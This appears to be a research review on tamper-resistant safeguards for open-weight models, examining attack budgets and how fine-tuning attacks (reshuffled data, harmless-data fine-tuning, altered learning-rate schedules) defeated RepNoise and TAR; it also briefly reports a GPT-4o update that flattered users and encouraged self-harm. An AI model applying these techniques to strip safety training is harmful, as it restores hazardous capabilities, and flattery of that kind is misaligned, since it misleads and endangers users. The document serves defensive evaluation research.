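# Do attacks outside a defense's stated budget count as breaks? Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI models

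## What is an attack budget, and what does it mean to break a defense?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input, anyone can download, run and modify. A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that a developer builds into the weights and hopes will survive later changes to them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put the number of proposed defenses in the dozens. Other researchers have since defeated many of them, with RepNoise and TAR the best-known cases. But most of the proposals promised resistance only to attackers with a limited number of training steps or amount of data, and some of the successful attacks exceeded those limits. Whether those attacks count as breaks depends on what "break" means, and people in this field use the word in more than one sense.

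The safeguard has to be in the weights because outside controls stop working once the weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own machines can screen requests, filter answers and ban users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of a public model can trivially disable any such filter, and that nobody can centrally monitor what they do.

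### Fine-tuning as an attack

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of new examples. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them, and shifts the weights slightly to improve those predictions. The batch size is the number of examples in a batch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the learning rate as a multiplier that controls how far each weight moves.

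Limiting one of these settings does not limit the others. A cap on steps, for example, does not cap the data, because 500 steps use 16,000 examples at a batch size of 32 and 32,000 at a batch size of 64.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute than fine-tuning all of a model's weights, because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes it as the leading method for adjusting a large network by updating a much smaller set of parameters.

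The same fine-tuning procedure that trains a model to write in a company's house style will also train it to comply with requests it used to refuse. A few harmful examples can be enough to overcome ordinary safety training, and even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens a safeguard by accident.

### Two kinds of safeguard, two kinds of score

One kind of safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The model may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. The other kind, often called unlearning, aims to remove that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an attacker who prompts an unlearned model into complying still gets nothing useful, because the model no longer has the dangerous information.

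Researchers score refusal by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and grading its answers. Some report the share of requests the model fulfills. Others use a graded measure such as StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

To score knowledge removal, most researchers in this dispute use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test that Li and colleagues built. It has 1,273 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25% on average. Guessing would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time, so a result of 26% is no evidence of leftover knowledge. Li and colleagues call the test a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself.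 They conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks what someone would need to build a weapon, though one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025), the undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. RMU, an existing unlearning method not designed to resist fine-tuning, lowered that to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back up to an average of 64.9%.

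But the score also needs a condition on capability, because an attacker can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing but also stops making sense, which makes it useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore count a tampering attack as successful only if the model complies more with unsafe requests while keeping most of its general ability. Their main results exclude any attack that lowers the model's score on a broad knowledge test by more than 10%. Some defenses rely on this condition. Their designers accept that harmful fine-tuning may succeed in its narrow aim, and try to make it ruin the model in the process.

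### The threat model and the formal claim

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defense itself because it makes the defense's claim falsifiable. If a defender never states what the attacker may do, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one does. For open-weight models, a trivial one would, because an attacker without limits could train a new model from scratch and ignore the safeguard.

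Anyone who downloads the weights can inspect them completely, and security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker also knows how the defense works. The open question is how much the attacker can do. The attack budget is the part of the threat model that limits the attacker's resources: steps, data, compute, settings, and number of attempts.

Attack budgets are older than open-weight language models. Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs, typically images, altered slightly to fool a classifier) limit the size of the alteration. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says one reason for this limit is that the alteration has to go unnoticed. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home doesn't have to avoid notice, so a cap on training steps needs some other justification, such as cost.

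From here on an invented example will help. Suppose a team publishes a defense called Latch, with this claim: after any fine-tuning run of up to 500 steps, by an attacker with full access to the weights, the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio stays at or below 35%. The team excludes two things from the claim, namely jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering) and pruning (deleting some of the weights). They tested twenty fine-tuning runs, all of which updated every weight, at three learning rates. (The figure of 500 is realistic: Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as their example of a reasonable compute limit.)

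Write θ for the released weights and a for an attack, so that a(θ) stands for the weights after the attack. Let B be the budget and A(B) the set of all attacks that the budget permits. Let S be a safety score, higher meaning safer, and t the lowest score the defender is willing to accept. The claim is then:

for every attack a in A(B), S(a(θ)) ≥ t.

For Latch, S is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, t is 65%, and A(B) contains every fine-tuning run of up to 500 steps that leaves the model generally capable. Any attack in A(B) that pushes S below t refutes the claim, but an attack outside A(B) does not, whatever its effect on the model, because the claim does not cover it. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to images: if defenders promise robustness to changes of a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack whose changes are small under a different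 measure is useful research but "is not a break of the defense". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim, which states the accuracy, the exact limit on the attacker and the attacker's access to the system in one sentence.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt at formal definitions, calls this kind of bounded claim weak resistance. The attacker can eventually get past the threshold, but only with more training than the attack budget allows. Strong resistance would mean that no amount of training is enough.

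The words "for every" make this a worst-case claim, which not everybody in the field makes. Tamirisa and colleagues, for instance, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it keeps its safety score high across a broad range of strong attacks, and they report an average over up to 26 of them. An average can hide a successful attack. If 25 attacks on Latch ended at 30% accuracy and one ended at 65%, the mean would be only 31.3%, even though an attacker would need just the one that worked. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) accept that average-case protection is useful, for example against people who weaken a safeguard by accident, but they hold defenders to the worst case against someone who means harm.

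Testing also cannot confirm the worst-case claim. A(B) contains every combination of learning rate, batch size, data and random ordering that fits into 500 steps, and the Latch team tried twenty. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries; a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. The tested range (the attacks the authors ran) is therefore nearly always narrower than the stated budget (the limits they wrote down). Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, note that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

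### Four relations between an attack and the budget

Now suppose four groups attack Latch, and each restores the model's accuracy to 60% while leaving its general ability intact.

| Relation to the budget | The attack on Latch | Is the claim as worded false? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the stated budget and the tested range | 500 steps at one of the authors' own settings, with the training examples in a new random order | Yes |
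| Inside the stated budget but untested | 400 steps with LoRA, which the authors never tried | Yes |
| Beyond a stated number but of the same kind | 2,000 steps, otherwise identical to one of the authors' runs | No |
| Of a kind the authors excluded | Pruning, with no fine-tuning at all | No |

The Latch team has little basis for disputing the result of the reshuffled run. They could call it a different attack because the examples are in a new random order, but nobody would want a safeguard that works only if the attacker uses the same order the team did.

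The LoRA run is the first case open to argument. The team wrote "any fine-tuning run", LoRA is fine-tuning, and 400 is less than 500, so the claim is false. The team might reply that they meant the claim to cover only the settings they tested. Real papers can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) ran their main tests at three learning rates, but as Qi and colleagues observe, they never explicitly made that range part of their threat model. A reader can't tell from such a paper whether the claim covers a fourth learning rate. Qi and colleagues ask defenders to state both which modifications a defense is meant to withstand and which ones they evaluated, which would prevent most disputes of this type.

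The 2,000-step attack leaves the claim true, and it requires only more steps, not a new method. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested longer attacks on six real defenses and four models. It kept the attack fixed and ran it for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, measuring harmfulness along the way. In all 72 runs against defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. That is a low bar, since any increase counts. One defense kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout, and some of the other attacks also damaged the model's general ability. But the defenses mostly delayed the attack rather than stopping it.

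Pruning also leaves the claim true, but in this case because the team explicitly ruled it out. A higher step limit would not have covered pruning, which is a different kind of tool. Whether defenders should be allowed to exclude a tool that every downloader has is a separate question from whether they set the right step limit.

### Three things a successful attack may refute

So far, "refute" has meant showing that the claim is false as worded. People who call an attack a break often mean something else, and there are at least two possibilities.

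Claims about a defense can include an explanation of how it works. Rosati and colleagues, for example, say that RepNoise resisted their attacks because it removes information about harmful content from every layer of the model. Such explanations matter because without one, nobody could justify generalizing from twenty tested runs to all runs.

Suppose the Latch team says that their method erased the model's knowledge of virology. Somebody then fine-tunes the model for 2,000 steps on text with no biology in it, and accuracy returns to 60%. The run is far outside the budget, so the team's claim about attacks within the budget stands. But their explanation is wrong, because the virology can't have come from the training text and must still have been in the weights. If the attacker had used virology papers instead, the model might have learned the subject again, and the result wouldn't contradict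 the explanation. When testing whether knowledge was erased, the content of the training data therefore matters much more than the number of steps.

The other candidate for what an attack breaks is the case for releasing a model with the defense, a decision that can't be reversed. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads at the time of writing and can't be recalled. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what real attackers will do, and they aren't bound by a 500-step limit. If they can easily run 2,000 steps, the attack may have destroyed the case for relying on Latch, even though Latch's claim is still true.

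An attack can also disprove a defense's claim without mattering much to a developer. If an attack reaches 36% accuracy in 450 steps, the Latch team's claim is false, but a developer who was comfortable with 35% should barely be concerned. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defense can at best make this sufficiently onerous. If they are right, the developer needs to know how much work the safeguard adds and for whom, and a 500-step limit helps only to the extent that the attackers who matter would give up after 500 steps.

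## What limits do defense papers put on the attacker, and why?

Few defense papers explain why an attacker would give up after a particular number of steps, and some never give a number. Some limits appear only in the experiments, so identifying a paper's assumptions about the attacker requires reading both the threat model and the experiments.

The table below lists the limits that four defenses put on the attacker. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed the earliest in *Self-Destructing Models*, where they tried to keep a very small language model from learning to guess a person's gender from a biography. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) protected image models in *SOPHON*. RepNoise and TAR are for chat models. The TAR row describes the August 2024 preprint because Tamirisa and colleagues later changed their budget.

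"Stated" marks a limit that appears in a paper's description of the attacker or of the defense's scope, and "tested" marks one that only the paper's experiments imply. The optimizer in the last column is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights.

| Defense | Kinds of attack | Steps | Data | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing models (Henderson and colleagues) | Stated: fine-tuning, including a search for good settings; more advanced methods left to future work | Tested: up to 1,000 | Stated: the attacker has little, and more is expensive | Tested: 50 tries per attacker, varying learning rate, batch size, steps and which layers to train |
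| SOPHON (Deng and colleagues) | Stated: any fine-tuning | No limit stated; tested: 5,000 in the main experiments | Stated: examples of the task that the defender wants to block | Stated: any; tested: three fine-tuning methods, five optimizers, several learning rates and batch sizes |
| RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues) | Stated: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired answers) | Stated: what the attacker can afford, with no number | Stated: same distribution as the defender's data; tested: up to 10,000 examples | Tested: three learning rates |
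| TAR preprint (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Stated: any attack that modifies the weights; tested: supervised fine-tuning | Stated: "such as" 1,000 to 5,000; tested: the same for hazardous knowledge, fewer for refusal | No limit stated; tested: several datasets, one of them new to the defense | Tested: four optimizers, three learning rates, three batch sizes, full fine-tuning and LoRA |

### Broad claims and narrower tests

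Deng and colleagues have the most permissive threat model. Their attacker may know about the defense and use any fine-tuning strategy for any number of steps. They aim to make fine-tuning the protected model no more effective than training a model from random starting weights on the same task. In their main test, they tried to stop an image classifier from learning ten new categories. After 5,000 steps, the protected model classified between 10.4% and 15.2% of the images correctly, where guessing would score 10%. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and an unprotected one reached as much as 85.1%.

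Those results are strong, but they only cover attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The method also trains the model to lower the attacker's average performance over a set of simulated strategies, not the performance of the best one, so it doesn't really aim at "any" strategy.

Henderson and colleagues use a similar benchmark but let the attacker choose the best option. They write F for the set of procedures that the attacker can try, and treat the size of F as a rough measure of the attacker's resources. With n training examples, the benefit of having downloaded the model is:

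advantage(n) = max over f in F of M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max over f in F of M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

Here M measures performance on the harmful task, θ is the released weights, θᵣ is a set of random weights, and Dₙ is a dataset of n examples. If the advantage is zero or less, the attacker would have done at least as well starting from random weights. Each attacker got 50 tries at finding good settings and could choose among them using the scoring data, which favors the attacker. The protected model still did about as well as a random one at every dataset size tested.

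This is a worst-case claim over F, with an explicit condition about data. Henderson and colleagues note that when data is plentiful, even a randomly initialized model may learn the task, in which case downloading the trained model saves only compute. They define a measure for that case too but leave testing it to future work.

Rosati and colleagues define success in training steps but measure the strength of their attacks by learning rate and number of examples. They claim that RepNoise generalizes to harmful examples it has not seen, as long as these come from the same distribution as the ones used to build the defense. RepNoise held up when they attacked it with five categories of harm withheld from the defense, but it could fail when they used a different set of harmful questions. They also concede that higher learning rates and more data can defeat it.

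The TAR preprint comes closest to a budget like Latch's. Tamirisa and colleagues give the attacker full access to the weights and "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 1,000 to 5,000 steps". The words "such as" make it unclear whether a 6,000-step attack is outside the budget or only outside the example. In the biology tests, 26 of the 28 attacks ran for 1,000 steps and two ran for 5,000. The preprint reports that TAR does not withstand the two 1,000-step attacks that used LoRA. Two failures in 28 are compatible with the preprint's claim, though they would disprove a worst-case claim that TAR withstands every attack within the budget.

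The tests of the refusal safeguard were much shorter than the budget. All five attacks made ten passes through 541 examples, which at their batch sizes comes to about 170 steps for four of them and 340 for the fifth, well below the 1,000 in the threat model. The paper states the same compute limits for both safeguards, but the authors tested only the other one up to those limits.

### Resistance at any budget, and resistance up to a limit

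RepNoise takes its criteria from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which asks four things of a defended model. It should resist harmful training, keep its general ability, hold up against harmful examples that the defender never had, and (optionally) remain open to harmless fine-tuning. The attacker's budget enters through the resistance condition. Write H(k) for the model's harmfulness after k fine-tuning steps and φ for the highest harmfulness that the defender accepts. The strong and weak forms of the condition are then:

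strong resistance: H(k) ≤ φ for every k

weak resistance: H(k) ≤ φ for every k up to some number K

The defender tries to make K as large as possible, but the definition doesn't give K a value. Someone has to set it by specifying the attacker's budget, and Rosati and colleagues adopt the definition without doing so.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* offers two options for φ. The stricter one sets φ at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. The looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The paper accepts the looser standard as an early research goal, but does not regard a method that meets only that standard as an actual defense.

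Whether RepNoise's own results count as a success depends on which test is used. The original chat model scored 0.05 for harmfulness before any attack. After the question-answering attacks, the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and the undefended model between 0.47 and 0.74. In all six attacks, RepNoise easily passes the looser test but narrowly fails the stricter one.

A bigger difficulty is that H depends on the learning rate and other settings as well as on k. To support the weak claim in its worst-case form, a defender would need the smallest K across all the settings an attacker might choose. The paper's advice to researchers partly addresses this. The advice is to test learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, with as much data and as many passes as possible. Defenders are also advised to design attacks that exploit knowledge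 of the defense. Three learning rates are a small sample by that standard.

The paper's framework covers only supervised fine-tuning. It leaves out reinforcement learning (training on rewards or preferences instead of example answers) and direct editing of the weights. Even strong resistance, which must hold for "every k", would therefore cover any number of supervised fine-tuning steps but no other kind of attack.

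### Why have a limit at all?

The most basic reason for limiting the attacker is that experiments have to end. Methods like SOPHON and TAR need limits at two stages, because the defender simulates attacks while building the defense as well as when testing it. For SOPHON, Deng and colleagues cap each simulated attack at 50 rounds because fine-tuning may never settle on a final result. For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues cap theirs at 64 steps to save computation, and still used eight data-center GPUs.

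This is a good reason to test a finite range, but it doesn't show that attackers will stop where the experimenters did, and it can't support a claim about more steps than anyone ran. A defense that survives 1,000 steps might fail soon afterward. In one 1,000-step attack on TAR, the attacker's training error on hazardous text stayed high and flat to the end. When versions of TAR built using shorter simulated attacks were tested, the flat stretch tended to end sooner. Error that stays flat until the end of a test is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay flat with more steps.

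Papers also limit the attacker so that defenses can be compared. If one team attacks its defense for 200 steps and another for 2,000, readers can't rank the two defenses. A single paper can avoid this problem by using the same budget throughout. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same 28 attacks on TAR and on the rival methods in their biology comparison, and Henderson and colleagues gave the released model and the random one equal search budgets.

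Stated budgets have not made defenses comparable across papers, because each team chose its own. For example, RepNoise scored at most 0.13 for harmfulness after the question-answering attacks in its own paper. In the TAR preprint, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time on a RepNoise model after fine-tuning, against 72.5% on an ordinary chat model. The data, attacks and scoring all differed, and the ordinary chat model was a newer one. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but a reader can't combine them into a single estimate of how much RepNoise helps.

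Comparability requires only that everybody use the same number of steps, and 100 would work as well as 100,000. So comparability doesn't help a developer judge how many steps a real attacker would use.

A drawback of a fixed set of tests is that defenders can build their defense around it. Tamirisa and colleagues added a simulated version of one type of attack to TAR after finding that this type broke earlier versions. With that addition, average biology accuracy after all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%, and accuracy after the attack that had broken TAR fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, about the score from guessing. The lower average suggests that the fix also helped against other attacks. But surviving an attack that guided the design is weaker evidence that a defense would survive attacks nobody has tried. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang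 and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that testing only near the simulated attacker can hide a defense's overfitting to that attacker, while defenders can't constrain what attackers do after release.

Henderson and colleagues limit the attacker for a different reason, which is that harmful data may be scarce and costly to collect. This reason at least concerns attackers rather than experimenters. Whether the data is scarce depends on the harm, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* instead assumes an attacker who has enough data but is short of compute. Scarce data is also a poor justification for a cap on training steps, because an attacker with few examples can train on them many times.

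### The pretraining argument in numbers

The remaining reason, that an attacker with enough compute could train a model without safeguards, is the only one that gives a natural limit. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the compute needed for pretraining (the long initial training that gives a model its general ability). *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* likewise assumes an attacker who lacks the resources to train a language model from scratch, and leaves attackers with more resources to policies that govern access to computing power.

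As an argument for some upper limit this is sound, but it doesn't support a limit anywhere near 5,000 steps.

A standard approximation puts the compute for training at 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Tamirisa and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters. If its developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, the cost was:

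6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

For the attack, the number of tokens is steps × batch size × tokens per example. Most of the TAR attacks used a batch size of 64, and the preprint's appendix gives a length of 256 tokens per example for two of its biology datasets. For 1,000 steps:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 64 × 256) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about one millionth of the compute used for pretraining, or two millionths if the examples were twice as long. Model size cancels out of the comparison, so the share is the attack's tokens divided by the pretraining tokens.

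| Attack at batch size 64, 256 tokens per example | Tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 16 million | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |
| 5,000 steps | 82 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0005% |
| About 920,000 steps | 15 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.1% |
| About 9.2 million steps | 150 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1% |

The preprint doesn't define a "significant fraction". If it means 1%, the stated reason permits about 1,800 times as many steps as the upper end of the stated range, and even a very strict 0.1% permits about 180 times as many. A defender who relies on this argument would have to test attacks far longer than any in the table of defenses, or admit that the step limit was chosen for another reason.

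The budget is also small relative to the attack data. The preprint's strongest attacks used 598,933 examples of hazardous biology text. At a batch size of 64, the 5,000-step budget covers 320,000 examples, a little over half of the data. A full pass would take about 9,400 steps and use 0.001% of the compute needed for pretraining. An attacker whose alternative was pretraining a new model would not stop partway through the data to save that much compute.

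The TAR preprint doesn't limit the number of attempts. Assuming 256 tokens per example, all 28 biology attacks together would use about 0.004% of pretraining compute. An attacker could run the whole set, keep the best result, and repeat this with new settings more than 200 times before reaching 1%.

Real attackers might not train for 9 million steps. They might run out of useful data long before that, lack the skill to find good settings, or lose patience. Any of these could justify a limit, even a low one, but each would need its own evidence about attackers, which the cost of pretraining doesn't provide.

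The papers also use "from scratch" to mean two very different things. For Henderson and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, it means giving a model random weights and training it on the harmful task alone. This takes little compute. In the SOPHON test, it took the same 20 passes through the data as the attack did. That comparison isn't useful for a chat model. Rosati and colleagues trained a random language model on 10,000 harmful examples, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness, higher than any other model in their comparison. They concluded that it was just mimicking harmful text from the dataset and was not a useful control. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pretrain the model before it could help with a harmful task. Training from scratch is therefore a modest, testable limit for the early image and text classifiers, but for chat models it is far beyond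 what any of these papers tested.

An attacker's alternative is pretraining a model only if there is no easier option. Henderson and colleagues observe, in discussing access restrictions, that malicious users can simply turn to an equally capable open model if one is available. The same applies to a safeguard inside the weights. If a comparable model without the safeguard is already public, the attacker only has to download it, and a safeguard that resists even a few hundred training steps may be enough to make the attacker switch.

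## Did the best-known breaks stay inside the stated limits?

The best-known attacks on RepNoise and TAR mostly stayed inside the stated limits. They come from a study that Qi and colleagues released in December 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Qi and colleagues say they kept strictly to the original threat models. Their most damaging experiments repeated the defenders' own attacks with the training examples in a different order. Some of their other results are harder to classify, mostly because the defense papers don't state their limits clearly.

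### How the two defenses work

Both defenses respond to the problem that ordinary safety training changes a model's behavior without removing the ability behind it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues showing that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. An attacker who removes the wrapper gets the old behavior back.

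RepNoise targets the model's representations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes on to the next layer. Rosati and colleagues train the model to minimize

E(harmless) − c₁ · E(harmful) + c₂ · N(harmful)

E is the model's error in predicting a text. Keeping E low on harmless text preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and the minus sign before the second term makes training raise E on harmful answers. N measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, so lowering N should leave little in them for an attacker to use. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the second and third terms.

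Most of the protection comes from the noise term. When Rosati and colleagues left it out and attacked with 10,000 examples, the model scored between 0.70 and 0.77 for harmfulness, about the same as an undefended model. They also apply the harmful-text terms at every layer, which seems to matter too. When they kept the earliest layers fixed while building the defense, it gave no protection against any of the three attacks they tried.

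TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, instead rehearses the attack. It starts much as RepNoise does, by pushing the representations of hazardous text toward random vectors. That step alone doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. In the second stage, the training program repeatedly runs a short fine-tuning attack on the current model, checks the result, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that similar attacks will do worse. For the biology safeguard, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds of this. With θ for the weights and a for a simulated attack, the program minimizes

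c₁ · (average over a of R(a(θ))) + c₂ · D(θ)

Here R is how confidently the attacked model predicts hazardous text, and D is the damage to its ordinary abilities. Calculating the correction exactly would require tracing how each original weight affects every step of the attack. As a shortcut, TAR calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried a version that simply maximized the attacker's error. The model learned to make that error explode in the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded almost as usual. When they used R instead, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

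### Where each result falls

Qi and colleagues chose these two defenses because both papers define a threat model and describe conditions under which the defense fails. They attacked the models that the original teams released, and checked with both teams that their own reimplementations were correct. For TAR, they tested only the biology safeguard, mainly in a second version that the TAR team asked them to use.

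The table classifies their results, along with one attack that Rosati and colleagues themselves found. For TAR, it uses the budget stated in the August 2024 preprint, which gives 1,000 to 5,000 steps as an example. Tamirisa and colleagues later cut this to 500.

| Defense | What changed from the defenders' main tests | Outcome | Relation to the stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Order of the training examples | In the worst of five runs, nearly as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates | Inside, and inside the tested range |
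| RepNoise | Training software | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Inside, but untested |
| RepNoise | Higher learning rate (Rosati and colleagues' own test) | Harmfulness of 0.74 | Unclear: no stated limit, but a published warning |
| RepNoise | 100 harmless examples in place of harmful ones | Much of the harmful behavior returned | Outside the main claim, inside a broader one in the appendix |
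| TAR | Order of the training examples | Above 60% on WMDP-Bio in the best run of each of three attacks | Inside, and inside the tested range |
| TAR | How the learning rate varied during the run | Most of the accuracy returned, consistently | Inside, but untested |
| TAR | Data unrelated to the removed knowledge | Most of the accuracy returned | Inside, but untested |
| TAR, first version | Only the format of the test questions | Above 45% on WMDP-Bio | Not a change to the weights, so outside the threat model |

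None of these attacks succeeded by exceeding a stated number of steps, so this study isn't open to the usual complaint that the attacker trained for longer than the defense was meant to withstand.

### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues' code always fed the examples to the model in the same order and, during testing, always took the model's most likely next word, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack with five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). At the two higher learning rates, the worst run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. With shuffling off, they reproduced the published results, so Rosati and colleagues had reported their numbers accurately, but each number came from a single ordering of the data.

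These runs are inside the budget on any reasonable reading because, like the reshuffled attack on Latch, they used the defenders' own examples, learning rates and code. They also contradict a statement in the RepNoise paper. After describing a successful attack at a higher learning rate, Rosati and colleagues write that RepNoise defends against all attacks at lower rates.

According to the same appendix, RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed, apparently the one used to build the defense. At the highest of the three main learning rates, the model withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. A defender can deal with this variation by building several models and releasing the most resistant one, but that doesn't help with the order of the attack data, which the attacker chooses.

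Next, Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks using a popular public training library. The attacks became more consistent, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. They also changed how the model generated its answers, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the software. But they did find faults in the original code. For example, it trained the model to predict the questions and the filler used to pad short examples, as well as the answers, which may have made the attacks weaker than intended. They also found that 75.3% of the test set appeared in the data used to build and attack the defense, although Rosati and colleagues describe their test examples as unseen. It is unclear which side this overlap favored, because the defense and the attack had both trained on the repeated questions.

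Either way, the threat model doesn't specify what software an attacker must use, and an attacker has no reason to use the defender's code or preserve its bugs.

Higher learning rates are a less clear-cut case. Rosati and colleagues found that one such rate brought harmfulness back to 0.74, as high as in any of their main attacks on the undefended model. At the highest of their three main rates, training for two passes through the data instead of one also restored harmfulness. Much higher rates ruined the model's writing, so the attacker has to find a setting that is neither too weak nor too destructive. They call this vulnerability their primary limitation, so nobody can fairly accuse them of concealing it. Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the range that the RepNoise paper claimed to cover.

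Still, the warning doesn't make the learning rate part of the budget. The RepNoise threat model limits attackers' time and compute, and raising the learning rate uses no more of either, because a run takes the same number of operations whether each update is large or small. A defender who wants to exclude high learning rates therefore has to do so explicitly and give some other reason.

The result with harmless data is the hardest to classify. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples containing no harmful questions or answers, and it regained much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. They got this result with two sets of examples, one that gave the assistant a new persona and one drawn from an ordinary instruction dataset. Neither run depended on extra compute, since both used less than half as much as the largest attack in the original tests.

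RepNoise's main claim covers fine-tuning on harmful examples from the same distribution as the defender's, so attacks that use harmless examples don't refute it. But Rosati and colleagues say in an appendix that RepNoise also defends against harmless and persona-shifting fine-tuning. Their evidence was weak. On a five-point harmfulness scale, the RepNoise model scored 3.4 after fine-tuning on ten persona-shifting examples, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model. After fine-tuning on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, it scored 2.13, which was worse than the undefended model's 1.68. They also built the RepNoise model for these tests with different settings from the one in their main tests.

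The new attacks therefore fall within the broader claim and count against it. In the persona result, though, some of the effect may have come from the prompt, because Qi and colleagues put their test questions in the same format as the training examples, which included an instruction to obey the user. Fine-tuning on the other set, which had no such instruction, also restored much of the harmful behavior.

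### TAR

Qi and colleagues reran three of the TAR team's own attacks, each 1,000 steps long. The preprint had reported two of them as complete failures, with accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third as a partial success at about 45%. In five runs with different seeds, the best result for each attack was above 60%. The original model, without TAR, scored about 70%.

A fixed data order had again hidden the variation, this time apparently by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues had turned on shuffling, but a later step in their code could switch it off or override the chosen seed. As with RepNoise, the published results were within the range of the five new runs.

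These reruns are as clearly inside the preprint's budget as the RepNoise ones. They also at least partly meet the condition that the attack leave the model usable, since a ruined model couldn't answer 60% of expert biology questions correctly. The attacks were the TAR team's own, and the team had presented two of them as examples of success. Those facts weaken a reply the team could make, that it had claimed resistance across a broad range of attacks and not in every run.

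In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level thesis at MIT, Zhang (2025) found that TAR made the model harder to tamper with than models without safeguards. However, the same attack succeeded from some random initializations and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because one success may be enough to let someone misuse the model.

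To find out why some attacks failed, Qi and colleagues tracked the attacker's training error. It jumped sharply in the first few steps, when the updates to the weights were extremely large. They suspect these updates damage the model, so the rest of the run can't recover the lost knowledge. They designed a learning-rate schedule to keep the start of training stable. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the biology accuracy every time.

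This resembles a problem Tamirisa and colleagues had noticed in their early design, where the model disrupted only the beginning of the attack. Their final design disrupted the simulated attacks from start to finish, but it may still have depended on disrupting the first steps of a real attack.

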